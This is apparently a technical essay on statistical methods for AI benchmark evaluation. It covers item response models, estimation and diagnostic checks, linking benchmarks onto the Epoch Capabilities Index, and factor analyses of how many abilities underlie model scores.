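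The choice between the Rasch model and the 2PL often matters less on long tests. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both to 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, after dropping 27 tasks that no run had solved and keeping the other 473. The 2PL fitted clearly better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The runs had solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, and with a range that wide, the correlation can stay near 1 even if the two models rank runs of similar ability in a different order. Qu and colleagues compared estimated abilities with average accuracy on seven benchmarks and found that the rankings differed more where items varied more in discrimination.

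### How many parameters to use

Adding parameters to an item response model doesn't worsen its fit to the existing data, provided the software finds the best solution. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria, correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in AIC and the logarithm of the number of test-takers in BIC. Lower values of either criterion are better.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four forms on each of their eight safety benchmarks, using about 170 models. The 2PL had a better AIC than the Rasch form on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch form had a better BIC on seven. The researchers kept the 2PL, arguing that the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark and that the BIC result reflected a heavy penalty on hundreds of extra parameters. This was reasonable because they wanted to select informative items. The disagreement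 between AIC and BIC is still a reason for caution, because there can be strong evidence that items differ in discrimination but only weak evidence about any particular item.

Adding a floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient automated judge passed some bad responses. Adding an upper limit did not improve it on any benchmark. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter form had a lower likelihood than the three-parameter form. This cannot happen at the true maximum, because the three-parameter form is a special case of the four-parameter form, so the researchers concluded that the optimisation had failed. Comparing the likelihoods of nested forms is an easy check on any fitting software.

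### Four ways to estimate the parameters

**Marginal maximum likelihood** treats the models' abilities as draws from a population, usually a normal distribution. For each model, the software calculates the probability of its answers at many possible abilities, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that ability is in the population. This average doesn't depend on the model's own ability, so the software can estimate the item parameters first, then estimate each ability with those parameters held fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the most probable ability given the model's answers and a standard normal prior, which is an assumption about plausible values before seeing the data. The prior pulls estimates towards 0. In the four-item example, E and F would move from ±0.86 to about ±0.5, and a model that passed all four items would get 0.93 instead of an infinite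 estimate.

**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) produces thousands of complete sets of parameter values, called draws, in which more plausible values appear more often. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty of each estimate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ran four sequences of draws, called chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws. If the chains give different results, none of them is reliable. MCMC is slow because each step processes the whole response matrix.

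**Variational inference** approximates the complicated distribution that MCMC samples from with a simpler one, such as a separate bell curve for each parameter, which the software adjusts to match as closely as possible. This is much faster than MCMC, but the simplification often makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Batzner and colleagues used it through py-irt, a package by Lalor and Rodriguez that can run on graphics processors to handle large data sets.

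**Neural estimators** train a network to produce the abilities and item parameters. PSN-IRT, a recent example, gives only a single best value for each. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds approximate margins of error after training, by working out how far the weights in the network's last layer could change without making the fit much worse. These margins don't include uncertainty in the earlier layers.

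### Where estimation breaks down

In real data nobody knows the true abilities, so researchers test estimators on simulated data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to generate response matrices under three common item response models, then compared all four estimators across 18,000 conditions. Classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators, such as variational inference, could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. AI data often combine these problems. For example, a benchmark with 12,000 items and 60 models may be too large for classical estimators and have too few models for scalable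 ones.

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues also found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well. An older rule of thumb is that a stable 2PL needs at least 200. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites that rule and describes an attempt to fit a 2PL to 15 models. The fit had not converged after two million function evaluations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when nearly all should lie between −3 and 3. A penalty had kept the discriminations reasonable, but the abilities and difficulties grew to compensate. The researchers fell back on the Rasch form, which ranked the models exactly as their plain scores did, and they counted this match as validation. If every model answered every item, the match is guaranteed, because Rasch abilities then depend only on the total score.

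Estimating an item's difficulty takes far fewer models than estimating its discrimination. Bulut fitted a Rasch-type form to simulated leaderboards with between about 27 and 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This was a best case because the data were simulated from the same formula, but it supports using the Rasch form when models are scarce. Adding items does little to make up for a shortage of models when estimating item parameters. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, while the error in abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. Quadrupling a benchmark's length therefore halves the error in abilities.

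The assumption that abilities are normally distributed is also doubtful, even for people. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 data sets from 273 studies twice, once assuming normal abilities and once estimating the distribution's shape. In more than half of the data sets, the two fits differed by at least 10 percentage points in the estimated share of test-takers below some ability level. Reliability usually changed little if the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting everything produced larger changes in some data sets. The ability distribution of a group of AI models can easily have two peaks, for instance one for small open models and one for the leading commercial ones, so fitting both versions is worthwhile here too.

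Fitting software can also fail to converge. Qu and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six benchmarks with 2,211 models each. The widely used R package mirt, run with marginal maximum likelihood, did not converge on four of them (GPQA, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro). The researchers attribute this to items that almost every model passes or fails, and to pairs of items with nearly identical answers. In their simulations, py-irt always finished but was much less accurate than the other methods. They were promoting their own algorithm and ran py-irt largely on its default settings for at most 1,000 rounds, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used similar settings, fitting its 2PL with py-irt for 1,000 rounds at the default learning rate.

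### The split-half check and priors

High discrimination estimates are especially likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose the 20 strongest models in a sample all pass an item and the other 20 all fail it. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit, even though the next few models tested might well break the pattern. An analyst who picks the items with the highest estimates will mostly pick items whose estimates are inflated in this way.

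Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect with the split-half check described earlier. They fitted a separate 2PL to each half of the models, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and examined the same items in the other. The table gives averages over ten random splits.

| Discrimination kept in the other half | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
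| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors make extreme values less plausible. One covers the items' discriminations and the other covers their intercepts, which combine discrimination and difficulty. The researchers report that adding the priors hardly changed most estimates, so the priors mainly affected the extreme ones.

The improvement is real but easy to overrate, because a prior strong enough to force all discriminations to be equal would score 100% on this check without showing which items are better. A test of prediction should therefore accompany the check, since it would detect a prior that was too strong.

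### Getting more from each answer

Since it is hard to add more models, some researchers try to extract more information from each response. A right-or-wrong mark discards information, because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 95% and one that gives it only 40% both count as right if no other option gets a higher probability. Takayama and Shimizu put the probability itself into the likelihood in place of the 1 or 0, a method they call fractional-response IRT. The same analysis can still include models that provide only right-or-wrong answers.

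They simulated 100 items and a starting group of 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. When the starting group had probabilities instead, adding models with right-or-wrong answers made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives precise and noisy answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level for the simulation rather than measuring it from real systems.

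The method also assumes that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same average for a given ability, which is not true of real data. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6, but it gets every question right if it always picks the most probable option. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM. For the 22 models that appeared in both, the HELM answers tended to give higher abilities. Converting the leaderboard's probabilities into choices removed much of the difference in accuracy, but not all of it, and the prompts also differed. In a ranking that mixes the two sources, models with only HELM results would have an unearned advantage. Probabilities are also unavailable for many current models, because the provider hides them or the model reasons at length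 before answering.

AI models also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Qu and colleagues model this by treating every mark as a random draw, with a "temperature" that sets how random the draws are. But all item response models treat marks as random, and with one answer per item, a higher temperature has the same effect as lower discrimination and easiness values, so the two cannot be separated using the response matrix. Their main practical contribution is speed. On the six large benchmarks, their algorithm was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative they tested.

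Repeated attempts at a task provide direct evidence of randomness in a model's results. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents attempt each task five times, Bulut replaced each 1 or 0 with the number of successes out of the number of attempts. A model that passes a task three times in five is then no longer scored as a clear pass or failure. Repetition makes each model's results more precise but adds no new models, so it only partly helps with estimating the item parameters.

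### A checklist for the fitted model

- **Check the data and the software first.** Bulut recalculated each run's average from its task results and compared it with the published figure where there was one. One run had a published score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. For MCMC, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* monitors whether the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat, which should be close to 1), how many effectively independent draws they contain, and how many steps went numerically wrong. For other estimators, refitting from several starting points can reveal an unstable solution.

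- **Simulate from the fitted model.** Jiang and colleagues recommend this, according to Bulut. Use the estimated parameters to generate artificial response matrices with the same number of models and items and the same gaps, refit them, and compare the results with the values that generated them. If the discriminations come back badly even when the formula is exactly right, the real ones are not trustworthy either.

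- **Predict held-out answers.** Estimate a model's ability from half of its answers and predict the rest, using item parameters from other model families. Then compare the error with that of a simple rule. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 coding agents whose language model and surrounding software had never appeared together in the data used for fitting. His item response model was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the average score of the same language model's other runs was off by 7.2. An elaborate method can predict well and still add nothing to a simple average. Criteria calculated on the fitted data are less demanding: when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added abilities to their item response model one at a time, AIC kept improving up to the fourth, the last they tried.

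- **Split the models in half.** Fit each half separately and compare difficulties, discriminations and the list of best items. Keep related models in the same half, or the two halves will agree partly because they contain near-copies. Resampling gives a fuller picture. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models from a pool of 122 and recalculated simpler difficulty and discrimination statistics each time, which gives a margin of error for every item.

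- **Test local independence.** For every cell, subtract the predicted chance of success from the actual result. Then correlate these leftovers between pairs of items, across models. If ability explains everything that the items share, the correlations should be close to zero. Large positive ones often come from questions about the same passage or near-duplicate items. The consequences can be severe, because six copies of one question would make the standard error about 2.4 times too small. Scoring such a group as a single item solves the problem. If the correlations are spread across a whole topic, the test probably measures more than one ability.

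- **Compare the ranking with the plain average.** If all models took all items, large differences need an explanation, and the analyst should be able to name the items responsible and show that their discriminations are stable. If models took different items, the average may be the one at fault. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, shows that averages become misleading when many cells are empty and items vary widely in difficulty. For example, a model that passes 80% of items with difficulty −1 has a Rasch ability of about 0.4, while one that passes 60% of items with difficulty 1 has about 1.4.

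## Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Many pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Recent models get almost everything right on the tests of 2020, and hardly anyone runs a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark. An item response model can still compare them if it treats each whole benchmark as one item and uses the average score in place of a right-or-wrong mark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the 2PL in different letters: C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a score implies:

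C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 80% on the easier benchmark. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, and dividing by the slope gives 13.9, so the model's capability is 120 + 13.9 = 133.9. Another model scores only 30% on the harder benchmark. The logarithm of 0.3/0.7 is −0.85, which puts this model 8.5 points below 150, at 141.5. The second model is therefore stronger by nearly 8 points, despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that the two models would score about 35% and 54% on a benchmark neither has taken, with a difficulty of 140 and the same slope.

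### Linking tests through shared models

The example took the two difficulties as given. In practice, an analyst can estimate the distance between them only from models that took both tests. If a model scores 82% on the easier benchmark and 18% on the harder one, its capability is about 15 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 15 below the second's, so the benchmarks are about 30 points apart. Psychometricians call this linking. Links can also form a chain, as when some models took tests 1 and 2 and others took tests 2 and 3. Without any link between two groups of models and tests, the data can't determine the distance between them, because adding 50 to every capability and difficulty in one group would leave all the predictions unchanged.

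A small overlap is nearly as bad as none. Suppose only one model took both tests, and it scored 18% on the harder one but would have scored 23% with a different harness. With that harness, the estimated distance between the tests would be 27 points instead of 30, and every model that took only the harder test would drop by 3 points relative to the models that took only the easier one. With ten shared models and independent errors of this size, the typical error in the distance would be about 1 point. If all ten ran on the same unusual harness, the error would still be 3 points.

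Shared models also help less when their scores are close to 0% or 100%. At this slope, a rise from 2% to 7% corresponds to 13 points of capability, so a small error in such a score changes the estimate a lot. Estimating a new benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty requires at least two shared models with different levels of capability.

Anthropic had little overlapping data when it placed Claude Mythos Preview on a scale of this kind. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the model's system card, few benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and Anthropic's internal data shared few tests and models with the public data. The model scored above the earlier trend, with large error bars. The estimated speed-up in progress was a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which earlier Claude model the analysts took as the turning point.

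### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to benchmark results collected by Epoch AI. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, whose setups are often inconsistent. When a model had results under several settings, the team kept the highest. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. About 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, and the average model has seven scores.

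They fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. To fix the scale's origin and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

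Using average scores instead of item responses let the researchers include benchmarks that publish only averages, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, contributes one score per model, the same as a benchmark with a few dozen. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

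Among models that set a record when they came out, estimated capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's growth is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The fit did not use release dates, so the formula did not force capability to rise steadily over time. Refitting on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks gave a median of 0.54 units a year, so the result does not depend on a few benchmarks.

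**Time horizons.** The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR results to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then used the line to predict the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Using only scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR result.

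This check is useful because METR's tasks come from a separate project. It is also easy to pass, since capability and time horizons both rose over the period, and any two measures that rise together will correlate. A harder test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

The fitted line also converts growth in capability into growth in time horizons. The paper's text gives a doubling time of around 5 months, but its footnote gives about 4. The footnote's arithmetic supports the lower figure. Time horizons grow with exp(3.69 × C), where C is capability, so if C rises by 0.55 units a year, they double every ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) years, or 4.1 months.

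**Training efficiency.** The researchers also estimated how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability was falling. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction per year, with a range of 1 to 50-fold. The estimate depends on how much capability a model gains from extra training compute alone, which they took from three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models each. The calculation puts this uncertain number inside an exponential, so modest differences between the Llama generations produce large differences in the result. Llama 2 implied a fourfold reduction per year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one.

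### Detecting an acceleration

A single long series of capability estimates could reveal whether AI progress is speeding up, which no short-lived benchmark can. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which benchmarks became harder at a constant rate while model capability suddenly began to grow faster. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimated capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first.

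With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the growth rate within two to three months when the speed-up affected all models. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the 38% rate, if one period in five contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct. The simulations also favoured the method because their scores came from the same single-capability formula it assumes. The researchers recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

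On the real data, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The ratio of 1.95 was below the researchers' threshold of 2. Later work by Epoch AI also dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

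Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The fourth used WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. A straight line fitted those results best. Developers may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions, in which case the acceleration is real but narrower than a general index suggests. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

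### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

The ECI grew out of this work and uses the same formula on a more convenient scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version uses Bayesian fitting with MCMC instead of least squares, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The published capability is the average of a model's MCMC draws, with a 90% credible interval.

The new version also treats noise more realistically. It assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score in a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the scatter is

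2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level, s. With s = 0.1, the standard deviation of a score is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Scores near 99% are still a poor guide to capability, despite their small scatter, because the curve is almost flat there. At a slope of 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points near 99% corresponds to about 20 points on the capability scale, while an error of 10 percentage points near 50% corresponds to about 4.

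A model therefore needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common 0-to-1 range, to enter the index. Once it qualifies, its scores below 10% or above 90% are included too. The index's question-and-answer page describes the rule more loosely, as a minimum of four benchmark results.

Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. These two models have no intervals because their values are fixed, even though their capabilities aren't known exactly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. On the Rosetta Stone scale the same two models were 0.84 units apart, so one of those units is roughly 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

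A benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty for interpreting the index. ARC-AGI (a set of abstract visual puzzles) and WeirdML, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
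| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would measure a model's capability more than twice as precisely as the same score on WeirdML, but WeirdML stays useful over a much wider range of capability. If the best models improved by 14 points a year on the common scale, they would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI. A shallow slope can mean that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, each of which may separate models sharply at its own level of difficulty.

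### Current values and the meaning of one point

Epoch AI used these values, among others, to analyse the trend in September 2026. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the data and refitting, not from the newer Bayesian method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Anchor |
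| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among earlier, non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 then reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line had predicted 168.0 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. The new score is about five months ahead of the trend, but just inside the interval. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. A second model at the same level makes a fluke less likely, though an error in the estimated difficulty of the hardest benchmarks could raise both scores.

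At the recent rate, the frontier advances by one index point about every 26 days. For a model with a capability near 145, one more point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so one point would correspond to an increase of about 15% in the time horizon.

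A one-point gap between two models is weak evidence that the higher one is better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are 0.8 points apart, and each has an interval about 6 points wide. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, because some of the error affects both. It is better to calculate the share of draws in which one model ranks above the other, which would probably be close to half for a gap this small. Refitting alone can move a model's score by as much as this gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.06 in the September one.

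It is also doubtful whether a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Under the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes exactly twice as much capability as going from 50% to 60%, but that ratio comes from the researchers' choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the two steps are equal. It fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.86 for the S-shaped curve and typical errors of around 10 percentage points for both. Changing the curve would hardly affect the order of models that are far apart, but claims about whether one jump was bigger than another are less well supported.

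A high value also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Testing the single number

The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability. An analyst can test this with the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If the assumption held, the residuals would look like random noise.

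Ho and colleagues found that predictions were good for most well-covered benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.81 where there were more than 40 scores. But some of the errors had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. In a principal components analysis of nearly the same data, the second dimension is also a Claude-like profile.

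A model that is especially strong in code gets a higher overall index value if most of its published scores come from coding benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with an overall value of 160.

Developers may also prepare for the benchmarks they like to report. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences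 nearly as large, so the gap could be due to chance. With only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, the test could also have missed a real effect of that size.

Ho and colleagues think the difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well on these benchmarks and most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 4% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 182 if the slope is 0.1, but 166 if the slope is 0.2, and it is hard to tell from scores near zero which slope is right. At a gain of 14 points a year, the best models should reach 50% more than a year later if the difficulty is 182 than if it is 166.

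Adding people to the data puts more strain on the single number. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do no better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both. An extension of the index from late summer 2026 therefore uses four abilities, and includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Its formula is

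score = c + (1 − c)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the weights a₁ to a₄ set how much each one counts on the benchmark. The weighted abilities are added together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The parameter d sets how high this sum must be for a good score, and c is the guessing floor.

Only 6% of the cells had a score, and at first, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The extension therefore adds the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. With these assumptions, every run produced the same four axes, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted left-out scores far better than a single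 number did, which is good evidence that one number is too few for this mix of people and models. The evidence for these particular four axes is weaker, because the data alone did not determine them.

Sparse overlap also limits the comparisons with humans. People rank above the best models on the legacy axis, but no model released after mid-2024 has results on the benchmarks that most clearly define that axis. On the agentic axis, six of ten runs placed the leading models of August 2026 at about the level of a skilled generalist. The other four placed the human groups much lower, which would mean the models were close to surpassing every group. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and the human positions on this axis depend on only a handful of measurements.

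## Counting the abilities behind a table of scores

Factor analysis is another way to test whether one ability is enough to describe a model. Published counts for language models range from one ability to eight. The studies covered different models and benchmarks, but they also used different statistical rules for counting abilities, and two rules can give different counts for the same table of scores.

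### Components and factors

Suppose three benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8. The analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Principal components analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the most variable weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of the total variance.

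When all *k* benchmarks correlate at *r*, there is a shortcut:

first eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1)r

If the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first eigenvalue. This is useful for checking papers that report only an average correlation.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from:

score = loading × factor + unique part

The unique part combines random error with any skill that only this benchmark tests. Unique parts are unrelated across benchmarks, so the correlations come only from the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the example, loadings of 0.89 reproduce all three correlations, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor, here about 80%.

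The same small table therefore gives three percentages. The first component holds 87% of the total variance, and the factor explains 80%. The component's figure is higher because PCA mixes in some of the unique variance. The factor also explains 100% of the common variance (the variance that the benchmarks share), as every one-factor solution does. For this reason, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) fitted three factors before calculating the first one's share of common variance. That share was 74.5% for 96 recent model configurations on 12 benchmarks, while the first principal component held 79.4% of the total variance.

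The example cannot show that there is only one ability, because a one-factor model with three loadings can usually reproduce three positive correlations exactly, whatever produced them. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so a one-factor model can fail to fit them.

### Rotation

In another example, scores on two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks have correlations of 0.8 within each subject and 0.5 between subjects. Two factors reproduce these correlations exactly, but the analyst can rotate the factors, like the axes of a graph, without changing the fit. Each cell in the next table gives the loadings on the first and second factors.

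| | Unrotated | Varimax | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mathematics benchmarks | 0.81, 0.39 | 0.84, 0.30 | 0.89, 0 |
| Both coding benchmarks | 0.81, −0.39 | 0.30, 0.84 | 0, 0.89 |
| Share of total variance | 65%, 15% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Without rotation, there is a strong general factor and a weaker one that contrasts mathematics with coding. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes each factor's loadings as uneven as possible, which replaces the general factor with two equal skills. An oblique rotation, such as oblimin, lets the factors correlate. This produces a pure mathematics factor and a pure coding factor, and the correlation of 0.63 between them reflects the general ability. The same data can therefore be described as showing either one dominant ability or two separate skills.

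All of this is exploratory factor analysis, in which every benchmark may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero and tests whether the resulting model fits the scores. This test is harder to pass, as long as the analyst chose the structure before seeing the scores.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

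With enough factors an analyst can reproduce any table, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding them. The oldest common one is the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. Another is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, in a scree plot, and stop where the curve flattens. Researchers also use fit indices, which measure how closely a solution reproduces the correlations.

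Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, compares the real table with random data:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Generate many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and benchmarks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 500.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the random tables' first eigenvalues, then of their second eigenvalues, and so on.
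4. Keep factors in order for as long as the real eigenvalue is above the random one.

The comparison is necessary because chance correlations also produce large eigenvalues. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) gives a formula for roughly how large they can get with *k* benchmarks and *n* models:

cut-off = (1 + √(k/n))²

For three benchmarks and 30 models, the cut-off is about 1.7, well below the 2.6 in the first example. For 40 benchmarks and 40 models, it is 4, so an eigenvalue of 2 or 3 would not be evidence of an ability, even though it easily passes the Kaiser rule.

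The most common version of parallel analysis, which uses principal components, can instead keep too few factors when there is a strong general factor. In the example with mathematics and coding, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The second is below 1, so neither this version nor the Kaiser rule would keep a second factor, however many models there were. The same could happen with Zhu's data. The first eigenvalue is about 9.5 out of a total of 12, which leaves 2.5 for the other eleven components together. A second component would need around 60% of that remainder to pass the cut-off of about 1.5 set by random data.

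A version based on common variance is more sensitive to small factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both versions on their eight safety benchmarks and found two factors with the principal-components version and three with the common-variance version. One fit index also supported three, while another did not reach its usual threshold with any number of factors. They describe the data with three factors but regard only "at least two" as well established.

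Related models also cause problems, because the rows are independent in the random tables but not in the real one. The 400 related models in the earlier example carried about as much information as 49 independent ones. With 12 benchmarks, the cut-off is 1.4 for 400 models and 2.2 for 49, so an analyst who treats all 400 as independent could accept a second factor that reflects a few large model families.

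### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit against complexity, then applied an oblimin rotation. The factors were comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

The evidence for these three factors is weak. The fit was poor, and 17 of the 29 models came from two developers, Cohere and OpenAI. Two large InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04, so that factor may largely separate those two models from the rest. A Bayesian analysis also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

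The results are also consistent with a strong general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the shortcut formula the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the total variance. The rotation spread this shared variance across several factors, whose correlations with one another range from 0.22 to 0.51.

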